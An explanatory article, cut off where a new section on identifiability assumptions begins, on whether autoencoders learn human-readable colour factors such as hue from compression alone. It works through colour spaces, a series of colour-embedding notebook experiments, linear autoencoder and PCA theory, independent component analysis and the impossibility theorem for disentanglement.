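# Do neural networks discover interpretable factors such as colour from compression alone?

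## Colour spaces, autoencoders and what it means to recover a factor

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through a narrow internal layer. Engineers use autoencoders to compress data and to produce short descriptions of it for other programs to use. The data needs no labels, because the network is trained only to make the copy match the original as closely as possible.

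The narrow layer cannot hold everything, so to copy the input well, the network has to keep whatever matters most for rebuilding it. One hope is that it will keep properties people already have words for, such as an object's position, size or colour. Each of these is a factor of variation, a property that varies across the data independently of the others. Colour is a convenient test because people describe it with three familiar factors (hue, saturation and lightness), simple formulas compute all three, and the whole space of colours is small enough to plot. The question is whether a network learns these factors from compression alone or only when someone has arranged for it to.

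The answer matters for interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, because a network's internal values are unlabelled. If compression alone tends to produce human-readable factors, researchers can look for familiar quantities and expect to find them. Otherwise, they must first work out what the network's variables are, and they always risk mistaking an unfamiliar variable for a familiar concept.

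### How an autoencoder works

The input is a list of *n* numbers, written **x**. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes from it a shorter list **z** of *k* numbers. The layer that holds **z** is the bottleneck, and each number in **z** is a latent. The second half, the decoder, receives **z** and nothing else, and computes a new list **x̂** with *n* numbers again. The usual measure of failure is the squared reconstruction error:

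‖**x** − **x̂**‖² = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²

Training averages this error over many inputs. An optimiser, typically some form of gradient descent, works out whether a small increase in each weight in both halves of the autoencoder would raise or lower the average. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats.

Suppose the input is a single colour, a dull orange with red, green and blue values of 0.804, 0.522 and 0.247, and the bottleneck has two latents. If the decoder returns (0.78, 0.55, 0.27), the squared error is 0.024² + 0.028² + 0.023², or about 0.002. A mid-grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) would give an error of about 0.157. No term in the sum refers to hue or any other named property. If the network learns a latent for hue, it is because that latent helped, directly or indirectly, to reduce these errors.

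The bottleneck has much more to compress when the inputs are images. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers, but if every picture in the collection shows one plain ball on a white ground, a handful of numbers (the ball's position, size and colour) determines all of them. A short code for such pictures has to contain that information in some form, but it may not represent the ball's colour in a way that a person would recognise.

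A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds random noise to the code before decoding it. Training also penalises codes that depart from a standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve centred on zero.

### One colour in several coordinate systems

Screens mix colours from red, green and blue light, and RGB lists the amount of each, either from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1. People find these numbers awkward to adjust, because making an orange paler without changing its hue means changing all three by different amounts. In the 1970s computer-graphics researchers therefore introduced HSV (hue, saturation, value) and HSL (hue, saturation, lightness), which both start from hue.

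Web designers call the dull orange above "peru". The table gives its coordinates from the *#cd853f* page of ColorDesigner, a conversion site. It also includes two calculated rows, one for a set of simple opponent axes and one for the polar form of CIELAB.

| System | Coordinates of the dull orange | Meaning of the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| RGB | 0.804, 0.522, 0.247 | red, green, blue |
| HSV | 29.6°, 69.3%, 80.4% | hue, saturation, value |
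| HSL | 29.6°, 58.7%, 52.5% | hue, saturation, lightness |
| Simple opponent axes | 0.524, 0.282, 0.416 | light–dark, red–green, yellow–blue |
| CIELAB | 62.3, 23.9, 48.4 | lightness, red–green (*a*), yellow–blue (*b*) |
| CIELAB, polar form | 62.3, 54.0, 63.7° | lightness, chroma, hue |

The largest of the orange's three RGB values is 0.804 and the smallest is 0.247, a spread of 0.557. In HSV, value is the largest number, and saturation is the spread divided by the largest number, or 69.3%. Orange lies between red at 0° and yellow at 60°. The green value is 49.3% of the way from the smallest number to the largest, so the hue is 49.3% of 60°, or 29.6°. HSL uses the same hue, but its lightness is the midpoint between the largest and smallest values, and its saturation is the spread divided by the largest spread possible at that lightness. The same orange is therefore 69% saturated in HSV and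 59% saturated in HSL.

Opponent axes describe a colour by its place between opposites: light and dark, red and green, yellow and blue. Human vision is organised in a similar way, and the colours in photographs tend to vary along similar directions. The table uses the simplest version, with axes (R + G + B)/3, R − G and (R + G)/2 − B. CIELAB, which the International Commission on Illumination published in 1976, has the same kinds of axes but is based on experiments with human observers. Its designers wanted equal distances in the space to look like equal differences in colour, and they do so closely enough for industrial use.

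HSL fits perception only loosely. *CSS Color Module Level 4*, the CSS Working Group's specification of colour for web pages, compares pure blue with pure yellow. Both have an HSL lightness of 50%, although yellow looks far lighter. CIELAB reflects this difference, giving blue a lightness of about 30 and yellow about 98.

### The cube on its corner

The RGB colours fill a cube with black at one corner and white at the corner diagonally opposite. If the cube stands on its black corner, white is directly above. The greys, where red, green and blue are equal, lie on the vertical diagonal between them. The height of any colour is proportional to the average of its three values, which is a simple measure of lightness. Seen from above, the cube is a hexagon with red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta around its edge. Hue is the angle around the diagonal, and saturation is roughly the distance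 from it.

The nearest grey to the dull orange is (0.524, 0.524, 0.524). The orange is about 0.39 away from it, at an angle of 29.5° around the diagonal. Pure red is 0.82 from the diagonal. The geometric angle never differs from the official hue by much more than one degree. Distance from the diagonal matches saturation less closely, because HSV and HSL divide that distance by the maximum possible at the colour's value or lightness. A very pale yellow, (1, 1, 0.9), is 100% saturated in HSL, although it is only a tenth as far from the diagonal as pure yellow.

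Changing the hue of a colour therefore means turning it around the grey diagonal. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) defines hue shifts as rotations about the [1, 1, 1] direction, and notes that some rotated colours land outside the cube, so the program has to bring them back in. For example, turning pure yellow, (1, 1, 0), by 60° towards green gives (0.33, 1.33, 0.33), which no screen can show, whereas adding 60° to its HSV hue gives green, (0, 1, 0). The two operations always agree only for turns of 120°, which swap the three channels around.

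Hue also loses its meaning near the diagonal. A pure grey has no hue, and the CSS Working Group warns that for colours that are almost grey, tiny changes in the values can swing the hue angle at random. Hue is also circular, so 359° and 1° are neighbours even though the numbers are far apart. Any single latent that represents hue as one ordinary number must therefore jump in value somewhere on the circle.

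HSV, HSL and the opponent axes each convert the three RGB numbers into three others, so they compress nothing. A program can reverse the conversion (for a grey, any hue gives the same result). An autoencoder with three latents could therefore store RGB, HSV or opponent coordinates and rebuild every colour perfectly, so saving space does not favour any of them. If a network learns hue, saturation and lightness, the cause must be a tighter bottleneck or something else in the training.

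Hue in this geometry also depends on which red, green and blue are used as primaries. *RGB coordinates of the Macbeth ColorChecker* (Pascale, 2006) lists coordinates for a printed chart that photographers use for calibration. Its orange patch is (224, 124, 47) in sRGB, the common standard for screens, and (167, 118, 54) in ProPhoto, which covers a wider range of colours. The HSV formula gives the same patch a hue of 26° from the sRGB coordinates and 34° from the ProPhoto ones. An experimenter who tests whether a network "found hue" has therefore already chosen one of several definitions of hue.

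### Four degrees of recovery

Experimenters can mean quite different things when they report that a network has recovered hue. Four degrees are worth keeping apart.

A factor is *decodable* if it can be read out of the code. The usual test is to freeze the network, collect the codes of many colours of known hue, and fit a small function, called a probe, that predicts hue from code. This is a weak requirement, since even raw RGB values meet it: a formula converts them to hue. The result also depends on the probe, so a claim that hue is decodable means little without a description of the probe used. For example, weighted sums of the RGB values give a colour's exact position on the red–green and yellow–blue axes, but no weighted sum gives the hue angle, which requires a further, nonlinear step.

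A factor is *organised* if its geometry in the code matches the structure of the factor. For hue, this means a ring on which orange lies between red and yellow, and magenta leads back round to red. A powerful enough probe could still decode hue from a code that scattered the hues at random, but that code would have no such ring. Hues already form a ring around the grey diagonal of the RGB cube, so a network that did little more than copy its input would also produce a colour wheel. A ring in the code becomes interesting when it is cleaner than the one in the input, or when the network had to extract it from something more complicated than bare colours.

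An *axis-aligned* factor has a latent, or a small group of latents, to itself. Researchers call a code disentangled if every factor in it has this property. Hue is not axis-aligned in RGB. Raising the dull orange's red channel from 0.804 to 0.95, with green and blue unchanged, lowers its hue from 29.6° to 23.4°, but also raises its HSV saturation from 69% to 74% and its value from 80% to 95%. An opponent code does better because lightness has its own axis, but hue and saturation still share the other two axes, as the angle and length of a vector.

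A factor is *used* if the network's output depends on it. Testing this requires an intervention, in which the experimenter changes an internal value and observes the effect. If the code holds hue as an angle, one can turn that angle by 120° and decode the result. A red car should come out green, with its shape and shading intact. Probes cannot replace this test because they can find information that doesn't affect the output. A network that reads handwritten digits, for example, may carry the colour of the ink through its early layers while its answers depend on shape alone. In an autoencoder, everything the decoder receives comes through the bottleneck, but two latents may both encode hue while the output depends on only one of them.

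The degrees are not strictly ordered. In a plain RGB code, hue is decodable and organised, and the picture on the screen depends on it, but hue has no axis of its own.

### What "compression alone" leaves in

Training by compression alone excludes labels such as "orange", captions that mention colours, and people's ratings of which colours look alike. The experimenter still has to choose the data, architecture, error measure and optimiser. Each choice can make some solutions more likely than others, and this kind of preference is called an inductive bias.

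Choosing training colours by hue, saturation and value can strongly influence what an autoencoder learns, even when no colour is labelled. *Experiment 1.1*, a programming notebook from a project on imposing structure on latent codes, generates training colours from an HSV grid because randomly picked RGB values might not suit a network that is meant to learn the colour wheel. One of its grids has 12 hues, 5 saturations and 5 values, giving 300 entries. Sixty of these are black, because every colour with value 0 is black, and another 48 are repeated greys and whites. Greys, black and white together make up 36% of this grid, but only 4% of the notebook's RGB grid, which has five steps per channel. Both grids cover the same RGB cube, but an autoencoder that minimises its average error will give far more weight to the grey diagonal when trained on the HSV grid.

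The error measure also involves judgements. The CSS Working Group gives two pairs of fully saturated colours, each pair 30° apart in HSL hue. The two blues, at 220° and 250°, look fairly similar, but the yellow and yellow-green, at 50° and 80°, look very different. Squared error in RGB is the same for both pairs, about 0.139. In Oklab, a recent refinement of CIELAB, the squared distance for the second pair is more than two and a half times that for the first. Training an autoencoder on Oklab error would therefore penalise errors in yellows more heavily. But Oklab comes from fitting a formula to a large dataset of visually similar colours, so using it in the loss reintroduces human judgement. RGB also reflects human vision, because its three channels correspond to the three kinds of colour receptor in human eyes.

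Some architectures have the factor built in. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* describes a network whose first layer applies rotated copies of each colour filter, so that a shift in the picture's hue produces a matching shift in the network's internal activity. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) rotates the input images instead, because rotated filters are exact only for steps of 120°. This leaves fewer artefacts when the network divides the hue circle into four. Both designs have hue structure before training starts, so finding it afterwards would be no evidence about compression. Ordinary architectures have weaker biases that are harder to spot, such as the number of latents.

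The optimiser is the least visible of the four. Training starts from random weights, and where several codes give equally small errors, the starting weights and step size can determine which one the network reaches. A clear hue axis in a single run may be luck, and checking this requires repeated runs from different starting weights.

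## Small networks trained on bare colour values

The simplest test gives an autoencoder one colour at a time, as three RGB numbers. *Experiment 1.1*, the notebook with the HSV grid, began a long series of such experiments. The researchers want to place chosen concepts at known positions inside a network so they can later remove them, and they practise on colour because its geometry is easy to see. *Experiment 1.2* tested whether a network would arrange bright colours as a colour wheel if it had to compress them into two latents. This notebook is the closest in the series to a test of compression alone.

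### A ring of bright colours

The researchers trained the networks on 538 fully saturated colours, using 269 hues at one-degree steps, each at HSV values of 0.9 and 1. They left out the band from teal to blue, which covers about a quarter of the hue circle.

The encoder computes 16 intermediate values from the three RGB values, and then two latents, z₁ and z₂, from those 16. The decoder has the same layers in reverse, and the whole network has 197 adjustable numbers. Between the encoder and decoder, the program normalises the latents by dividing both by √(z₁² + z₂²), which puts the point (z₁, z₂) one unit from the origin.

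The network trained for 500 passes through the data, with one weight update per pass, and ended with a mean squared error of 0.0162 per channel. When plotted, the codes formed a ring with the hues in the right order and a gap between teal and blue. The ring's angle changed between runs because the starting weights were random, but the order and the gap stayed the same. The researchers concluded that the network had clearly learned a circular representation and thought normalisation had probably helped. In their project overview, *DevInterp experiments with color embeddings*, they write that the network discovers the colour wheel but "needs some help" from normalisation.

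Normalisation scales each pair of numbers to unit length, which puts it on a circle, so an untrained network's codes would also have lain on one. The trained network could have discovered only the order of the hues and the gap.

Both were already in the data. The colours differ in little except hue, and hues already form a loop in the RGB cube. Colours that are close together in the cube generally get similar codes, because small changes in the input of such a network usually cause small changes in its latents. Mapping the loop once around the circle is then an easy way to keep different hues apart. The raw RGB values also have the same gap, although the researchers took it as a sign that the network was structuring the hues rather than memorising them. Feeding the missing colours to the trained network would have shown whether they landed in the gap in the right order, but the notebook doesn't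 include that test.

A colour's position on the ring also depends a little on its brightness, as well as its hue. In the three codes that the notebook prints, dimming pure red from 1 to 0.9 moves its code about 1.4° around the ring, slightly further than a one-degree change in hue does. This shift is too small to change the order of the colours.

### The same ring without a network

A fixed projection with no learning produces much the same picture. The researchers did not make this comparison, but the calculation is short.

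Two latents can encode a colour's position on the plane perpendicular to the grey diagonal of the RGB cube. The pure hues then form a regular hexagon, in hue order. A decoder can rebuild each colour from this position and the average height of all the training colours along the diagonal. This loses only the colour's own height, which depends on *m*, the mean of its red, green and blue values.

Around the full ring of pure hues, *m* rises steadily from 1/3 at red to 2/3 at yellow, falls back to 1/3 at green, and repeats this pattern through cyan, blue and magenta. Its average is 1/2. Using 1/2 in place of the true *m* shifts all three channels by the same amount, so the mean squared error per channel is the variance of a quantity spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3:

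mean of (*m* − 1/2)² = (1/3)² / 12 = 1/108 ≈ 0.0093

For the notebook's own 538 colours, with their gap and two brightness levels, the same projection has an error of 0.0089. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, gives the best flat projection, with an error of 0.0081. The trained network's error was twice that of PCA.

The comparison slightly favours the hexagon, which uses two free numbers per colour, while a normalised code has only one, its angle. But one number is nearly enough for these colours. A decoder given the exact hue that always returned a brightness halfway between the two levels would have an error of about 0.001. The network's error was much higher, probably because 500 small adjustments were too few. Longer training might well have produced a better code, but the ring in the notebook comes from a network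 that compressed its colours less well than a fixed projection.

The researchers seem to have expected a hexagon. *Experiment 1.7*, a later notebook, lists a unit-length term for vivid colours, intended to make the wheel circular "rather than hexagonal".

### Adding brightness and saturation

Bright, saturated hues make up a small part of colour space. When the researchers let brightness vary, and later saturation, they added penalties to keep the codes in a recognisable colour wheel. A penalty is an extra term in the training loss that grows as the codes move away from a desired shape.

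*Experiment 1.3* has three latents and two penalties. The first, (‖**z**‖ − 1)², replaces the compulsory normalisation and pulls codes towards unit length. The second, z₃², keeps the codes close to the plane of the first two latents. Training had five phases, starting with 12 pure hues, then using 360, then adding progressively darker versions down to a value of 0.2. Over these phases, the researchers reduced the flatness penalty to zero and strengthened the length penalty. The final codes formed a cone or dome, with bright hues around the rim and dark colours towards the tip.

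The researchers credited the penalties and the phased training with separating hue and brightness into different geometric features. But the training colours already form nearly a dome in RGB space. A fully saturated colour always has at least one channel at zero, so these colours lie on the three faces of the RGB cube that meet at black, with the brightest hues along the outer edge. Three latents are enough to copy the input directly, and a rounded copy would look like the dome. The researchers also found that the final shape was very sensitive to the penalty weights.

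Later notebooks cover the full range of colours with four latents. The unit-length constraint removes one degree of freedom, leaving three, as many as RGB has, so the bottleneck is no longer narrower than the data. The extra terms in *Experiment 1.7* have the following roles.

| Term | Colours it acts on | Effect on the codes |
|---|---|---|
| Unit length | all, with an additional term for vivid colours | pulls them to distance 1 from the origin |
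| Planarity | those with the label "vivid" | pushes the third and fourth latents towards zero |
| Repulsion | all | spreads them apart in angle |
| Anchor | those with the label "red" | pulls them towards the point (1, 0, 0, 0) |

During training, formulas assign the labels at random, to imitate the unreliable labels a real dataset might have. The chance that a colour is labelled vivid is half of (saturation × value)¹⁰⁰. On the notebook's grid, one step down from full saturation or full value makes that chance less than one in 100,000, so in practice only the 36 pure hues receive the label, each about half the time. The resulting codes formed a smooth ball with the hues around its rim, and the reconstruction error was 0.0004. This is not a case of a network finding HSV by itself, because the formula uses HSV's own saturation and value, and the labels identify which colours belong on the wheel.

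The labels fix the position of red and put vivid colours on a plane, but they don't specify that orange goes between red and yellow or that green goes a third of the way round. The network learned that order from the data, and the repulsion term helped space out the hues.

In earlier notebooks, training began with only the six primary and secondary colours. The researchers roughly estimate that a quarter of those runs put the hues out of order on the wheel, and the later phases then produced badly distorted codes. They saw no runs with the hues out of order once they trained on all colours from the start, though they don't say how many runs they made. Their explanation is that six points contain too little information about how the space should unfold, whereas any crumpling is penalised straight away when greys, black and white are included.

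This is consistent with training to minimise reconstruction error. A decoder can rebuild six isolated colours from six well-separated codes in any order around a ring. A wrong order raises the error only when the data also contain the colours in between, because the decoder's output must then jump back and forth between distant colours as the code changes. A two-dimensional wheel in the correct order therefore depends on a dense sample of colours as well as on the size of the bottleneck.

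### Removing the plane and removing hue

The series also includes a near-control, *Experiment 2.5*, in which the researchers removed the planarity term but kept unit length, repulsion and the anchor for red. The colour wheel disappeared, although similar colours still had similar codes. Red was at its anchor, but the researchers describe the positions of the other vivid hues as arbitrary. The largest reconstruction error for any test colour was 0.00028, about a tenth of the largest in the previous notebook, which included the planarity term.

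So the network could rebuild colours at least as well without a hue plane, and it did not form one on its own. But this result comes from a single run, and the researchers looked at the four-dimensional codes from only three fixed directions, so they might have missed a tilted or bent ring. In terms of the four degrees of recovery, hue no longer had its own latents but may still have been organised.

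*Experiment 2.7* restores the planarity term and tests whether the decoder depends on the hue plane. After training, the researchers set every weight into or out of the first two latents to zero. All the colours came out grey. The largest error rose from 0.0011 to 0.31 and the median from 0.000015 to 0.008, though colours that were already grey or dark changed little. Red, green and blue turned nearly black, while yellow, cyan and magenta turned nearly white. The researchers attribute this to the RGB cube, where the three primaries are closer to black and the three secondaries closer to white. In this network, hue was axis-aligned, with two latents to itself, and the decoder used them. But the planarity term had put hue there, so the deletion shows that the term worked, not where hue would have gone without it.

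In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) extended the project with firmer experiments. They trained 60 networks per experiment from different starting weights, on an even grid of 512 RGB colours. They also used far fewer labels. On average, only 108 of the 96,064 training examples (each grid colour recurs many times) carried the label for vivid colours, yet this was enough to arrange the hues as a wheel on the chosen plane. That so few labels were enough suggests that the wheel is close to the network's usual way of coding colours. However, the input was bare RGB values, and the network only has to rotate the RGB cube to produce the wheel.

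Fraser and Wielopolski repeated the deletion of the hue plane. It added 0.33 to the error for red and 0.31 for cyan, and nothing measurable for black, grey and white. They also tried a milder intervention, which removes the two latents from each code as the network runs and leaves the weights unchanged. This added only 0.18 for red. Even the grey closest to pure red would give an error of 0.22, so the output must have kept a slight reddish tint.

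Their experiments on red alone show that an anchor can fix where a colour goes without making its latent represent only that colour. In one group of networks, terms of the loss pulled red towards the first latent and vivid colours onto the plane. When the researchers deleted the first latent's weights in the best of these networks, the error rose by 0.33 for red and 0.34 for cyan, and stayed the same for lime, purple and the greys. The latent intended for red had become an axis running from red to cyan, much like an opponent axis. To get a latent for red alone, they needed a fifth latent and further terms that pushed every colour away from its axis before red moved onto it. The precision of the deletion still varied a good deal across the 60 runs.

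### Controls that would isolate compression

A test of compression alone on bare colours would need two latents and no normalisation, because normalisation imposes the circle. It would also need to omit labels and penalties, which impose the plane. The training colours would need to cover the RGB cube evenly, and the test would need dozens of runs with different starting weights. A linear baseline would show how much of the structure is already present in a flat projection of the input.

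Fraser and Wielopolski meet two of these conditions by using an even grid and many runs. But they normalised every code, kept the extra terms in every experiment, gave their networks four or five latents for three-number colours, and reported no linear baseline. These aren't faults in their work, because they set out to control where concepts go. No published study of bare colours seems to have run all the controls together.

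In an evenly filled RGB cube, colours have the same variance, 1/12, in every direction. A linear baseline that projects the cube onto any flat plane of two latents therefore has the same mean squared error, 1/36 per channel, or about 0.028. Discarding lightness and keeping the hue plane is no better than discarding the blue channel. If dozens of nonlinear networks trained under the same conditions still learned a hue wheel, that result would have to come from how they bend the colour space to fit it into two latents, or from the optimiser.

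## What reconstruction error determines and what it leaves open

Minimising reconstruction error partly constrains the code a network learns. For linear networks, whose layers compute only weighted sums, these constraints are known exactly. For nonlinear networks, the main theorems show that very different codes can fit the data equally well. Later theorems add assumptions that leave only one possible code.

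### Linear autoencoders

A linear autoencoder has an encoder matrix **B**, which turns *n* inputs into *k* latents, and a decoder matrix **A**, which turns the latents into *n* outputs, so the network multiplies each input vector by **AB**. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that only one product **AB** minimises the squared error. It projects each input vector perpendicularly onto the subspace spanned by the first *k* principal components, and the remaining error is the variance along the components it leaves out. Training cannot get stuck in a local minimum with higher error, because at every other point where the gradient is zero, some small change in the weights lowers the error.

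The theorem fixes the subspace but not the axes within it. For any invertible *k* × *k* matrix **C**,

**AB** = (**AC**)(**C**⁻¹**B**)

so the encoder can rotate, stretch or shear the latents and the decoder can undo the change at no cost. Baldi and Hornik expected ordinary training to end with a rather random-looking **C**. They thought this was why earlier simulations had not revealed the connection with PCA, and why the work in those simulations seemed to be spread evenly over the latents.

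Researchers can recover the axes with extra steps. *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (Plaut, 2018) shows how to compute the principal directions from the trained weights. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) proves that they can be recovered from the decoder's weights when the loss includes a common penalty on the squared weights. But rotating the latents doesn't change the sum of the squared weights, so even with this penalty a single latent need not line up with a single component.

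Making only the encoder nonlinear changes little. A linear decoder with *k* latents can produce only points on a flat *k*-dimensional surface, so the best any encoder can do is choose the point on it nearest to the input. Bourlard and Kamp (1988) concluded in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition* that such networks with one hidden layer can at best carry out PCA. *Autoencoders reloaded*, a later review of their result, restates this conclusion.

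### What PCA selects in colour

Suppose that the red, green and blue values in a set of colours all have variance *v*, and that every pair of channels has correlation *r*. Along a direction of unit length with components *a*, *b* and *c*, the variance is

*v*(*a*² + *b*² + *c*²) + 2*rv*(*ab* + *bc* + *ca*) = *v*(1 − *r*) + *rv*(*a* + *b* + *c*)²

Along the grey diagonal, all three components equal 1/√3, so (*a* + *b* + *c*)² is 3 and the variance is *v*(1 + 2*r*). In every direction perpendicular to the diagonal, the components add up to zero, so the variance is *v*(1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.9, the variance is 2.8*v* for grey (about 93% of the total) and 0.1*v* for each of two perpendicular chromatic directions (about 3.3% each).

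PCA can therefore distinguish lightness, but all chromatic directions have equal variance. PCA software will still return two chromatic axes, but a slightly different sample could rotate them to any angle within the chromatic plane. The table shows the consequences for a linear autoencoder.

| Latents | What the best code keeps | Variance lost | What the error leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lightness | 6.7% | the latent's scale and sign |
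| 2 | lightness and one chromatic direction | 3.3% | which chromatic direction, and how the latents mix it with lightness |
| 3 | everything | 0% | all the axes |

Lightness is guaranteed its own latent only when there is one latent. With two, the code also loses part of the hue. If the second direction runs from red to cyan, pure yellow and pure magenta get identical codes, because they have the same lightness and the same position along that direction. If the average training colour is grey, the decoder reconstructs both as the pink (1, 0.5, 0.5).

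If the correlations between channels are slightly unequal, the two colour directions no longer have equal variance, so PCA gives definite axes. Suppose green has a correlation of 0.95 with both red and blue, while red and blue have a correlation of 0.85. The lightness direction then has 94.5% of the variance, a direction from orange to azure has 5%, and one from magenta to green has 0.5%. The last two are opponent axes, though not exactly red–green and yellow–blue, and hue is still an angle in the plane they span.

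PCA also depends only on the data's variances and correlations. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) constructs data with a hidden direction that linear autoencoders miss and nonlinear ones can learn. Nonlinear networks could therefore discover more about colour than PCA does, but the range of codes they could learn is also far larger.

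### Recoding the latents

Let *E* be a nonlinear encoder, *D* its decoder and *h* any invertible function of the latents. A second network can encode **x** as **z** = *h*(*E*(**x**)) and decode **z** as *D*(*h*⁻¹(**z**)). The two networks give the same output for every input, so they have the same reconstruction error on any dataset, by any measure.

For example, a code with three latents might use one for lightness and two for position on the hue plane. A second code could rotate that plane by an angle that grows with lightness, from 0° at black to 90° at white. A dark orange would rotate by perhaps 27° and a mid-toned orange by 47°, so the same direction on the plane would mean different hues depending on lightness. A decoder that reverses the rotation could still reconstruct every colour with no added error.

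An exact reconstruction guarantees two of the four degrees of recovery. Hue is decodable, because the decoder followed by the HSV formula is itself a probe, and hue is used, because the decoder has no other source for the hue in its output. Whether hue is organised or axis-aligned depends on *h*, and the error contains no information about *h*. Both guarantees weaken when the reconstruction is only approximate. For instance, a small object may cover too few pixels for its colour to affect the average error much.

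Real networks can compute some choices of *h* more easily than others. The twisted code needs extra computation in both halves of the network, so gradient descent may well be more likely to find the straight one. That bias would come from the architecture and the optimiser, and it might not appear in a different network.

### Requiring independent factors

One way to narrow the choice of latents is to require more than good reconstruction. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the data are mixtures of statistically independent sources, as when several microphones pick up several voices, and looks for latents that are also independent. Independence means that the value of one latent gives no information about the others, which is close to the everyday idea of separate factors.

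Independence does not help when the sources are Gaussian. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be independent standard Gaussian factors, for instance lightness and position on a red–green axis, measured in suitable units. A 45° rotation gives two new variables:

*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2, *u*₂ = (*z*₂ − *z*₁)/√2

The joint density of *z*₁ and *z*₂ is proportional to exp(−(*z*₁² + *z*₂²)/2), which depends only on distance from the origin. A rotation leaves that distance unchanged, so *u*₁ and *u*₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. But increasing *u*₁ makes a colour both lighter and redder. Even with unlimited data, no statistical test could show whether the original factors were lightness and redness or the blends *u*₁ and *u*₂.

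*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that, for linear mixtures, the problem disappears when the sources are not Gaussian. For example, two independent, evenly spread variables fill a square, and a 45° rotation turns the square into a diamond. A point near the diamond's left or right corner must be close to the middle vertically, so the rotated variables are no longer independent. Factors are called identifiable when the data and the assumptions determine them up to their order and scale. For colours that fill the RGB cube evenly, linear ICA would identify red, green and blue.

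This protection does not extend to nonlinear mixtures. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 how to take any two variables, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and compute from them a new one that is independent of *x*₁. One way is to rank each *x*₂ among all the cases with the same *x*₁. The rank, as a percentile, is spread evenly from 0 to 100 whatever *x*₁ is. If the red and green channels are standardised Gaussians with a correlation of 0.9, this means replacing green with (*G* − 0.9*R*)/0.44, converted to a percentile. Red then counts as an independent factor, but green or blue would too if the procedure had started from it. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*, call it absurd that, on independence alone, any observed variable could pass as an independent component. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Hyvärinen describes the solution as "highly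 non-unique" for data with no structure in time.

The evenly filled RGB cube is a simple example of this. Red, green and blue are independent there by construction, and hue, saturation and value are independent too. Value is the largest channel, and whatever it is, the other two channels are evenly spread between zero and that maximum. Hue and saturation depend only on the ratios between channels, so knowing the value gives no information about either. The middle channel is also evenly spread between the smallest and the largest, which makes hue independent of saturation. A similar calculation shows that hue, saturation and lightness in HSL are independent as well. All three systems therefore describe the same colours with three independent factors.

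The dull orange with RGB values (0.804, 0.522, 0.247) can also be described by its percentiles for hue, saturation and value, which are 8, 48 and 52. If colours are spread evenly through the RGB cube, these percentiles are also spread evenly through a cube, so the three factors are independent in both descriptions. A training objective that requires only independent factors therefore does not favour either description.

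### The impossibility theorem

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a form of this ambiguity for disentangled codes. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible recodings that have the same joint distribution as the original factors, but in which every new variable depends on every old one.

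The proof extends the 45° rotation to factors with other distributions. It converts each factor to a percentile and then to the Gaussian value with that percentile. It rotates these values so that each new value mixes all the old ones, then reverses the two conversions.

For example, suppose that lightness and a second factor are independent and each spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that a colour has values of 0.8 and 0.5. The matching Gaussian values are 0.84 and 0. After a 45° rotation they are 0.60 and −0.60, which convert back to 0.72 and 0.28. If the second factor rises to 0.8 while lightness stays the same, the recoded values become 0.88 and 0.50, so changing one factor has changed both recoded values. Across many colours, the recoded values are still independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1.

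A decoder that undoes the recoding produces exactly the same data. A learning method that receives only the data cannot determine which set of factors generated them, so its code must be entangled with at least one of the two sets. More data cannot help, because both sets produce the same distribution. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models to test existing methods in practice.

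The theorem rules out a guarantee of disentanglement that holds for arbitrary data without assumptions. It doesn't predict that a particular network will fail. Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias can exploit, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge on the disentangled solution. The theorem also doesn't imply that information about the factors is missing, since every recoding in the proof is invertible and the original factors remain decodable. If networks often learn a lightness axis, the explanation must involve properties of both the networks and the colours.

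### Hue is a circle

Hue also poses a problem that no amount of data or training can fix, because a single continuously varying latent cannot have a different value for every hue.

To see why, let *q*(*h*) be the latent's value at hue *h*, and compare each hue with the one opposite:

*d*(*h*) = *q*(*h*) − *q*(*h* + 180°)

Moving halfway round the circle swaps the two hues, so *d* changes sign. Because *d* is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where two opposite hues share one latent value. For pure hues, opposite colours such as red and cyan add up to white, so the decoder's best single output for such a pair is their average, mid-grey.

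A network can still make the average error small, for example with a latent that rises steadily through 350° of the hue circle and drops back over the remaining 10°. Only the hues in that narrow band would be reconstructed badly. Narrowing the band requires a steeper function and usually larger weights, and the drop never disappears completely. A latent that appears to encode hue should therefore have such a drop somewhere, and a fair test has to include colours on both sides of it.

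Two latents can encode the hue circle as (cos *h*, sin *h*), but this fails at grey. Around any grey there are slightly tinted colours of every hue. These colours are almost identical, but this code would spread them around a circle of radius 1. No continuous encoder can do that, because the codes must meet at one point as the tint fades to nothing.

Multiplying both numbers by the colour's distance from the grey diagonal solves the problem. The circles then shrink smoothly to a point at grey, and the result is a position on the hue plane. For colours that include greys, a continuous code can do no better than to represent hue as an angle in this plane and distance from grey as the radius. The code can keep the plane separate from lightness, but it cannot give hue latents that are independent of saturation.

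### Assumptions that make factors identifiable

Since 2018, theorists have found several sets of assumptions under which the impossibility theorem no longer applies, each of which rules out some of the recodings. Whether a network can identify colour this way depends on whether the assumptions hold and which factors they identify.

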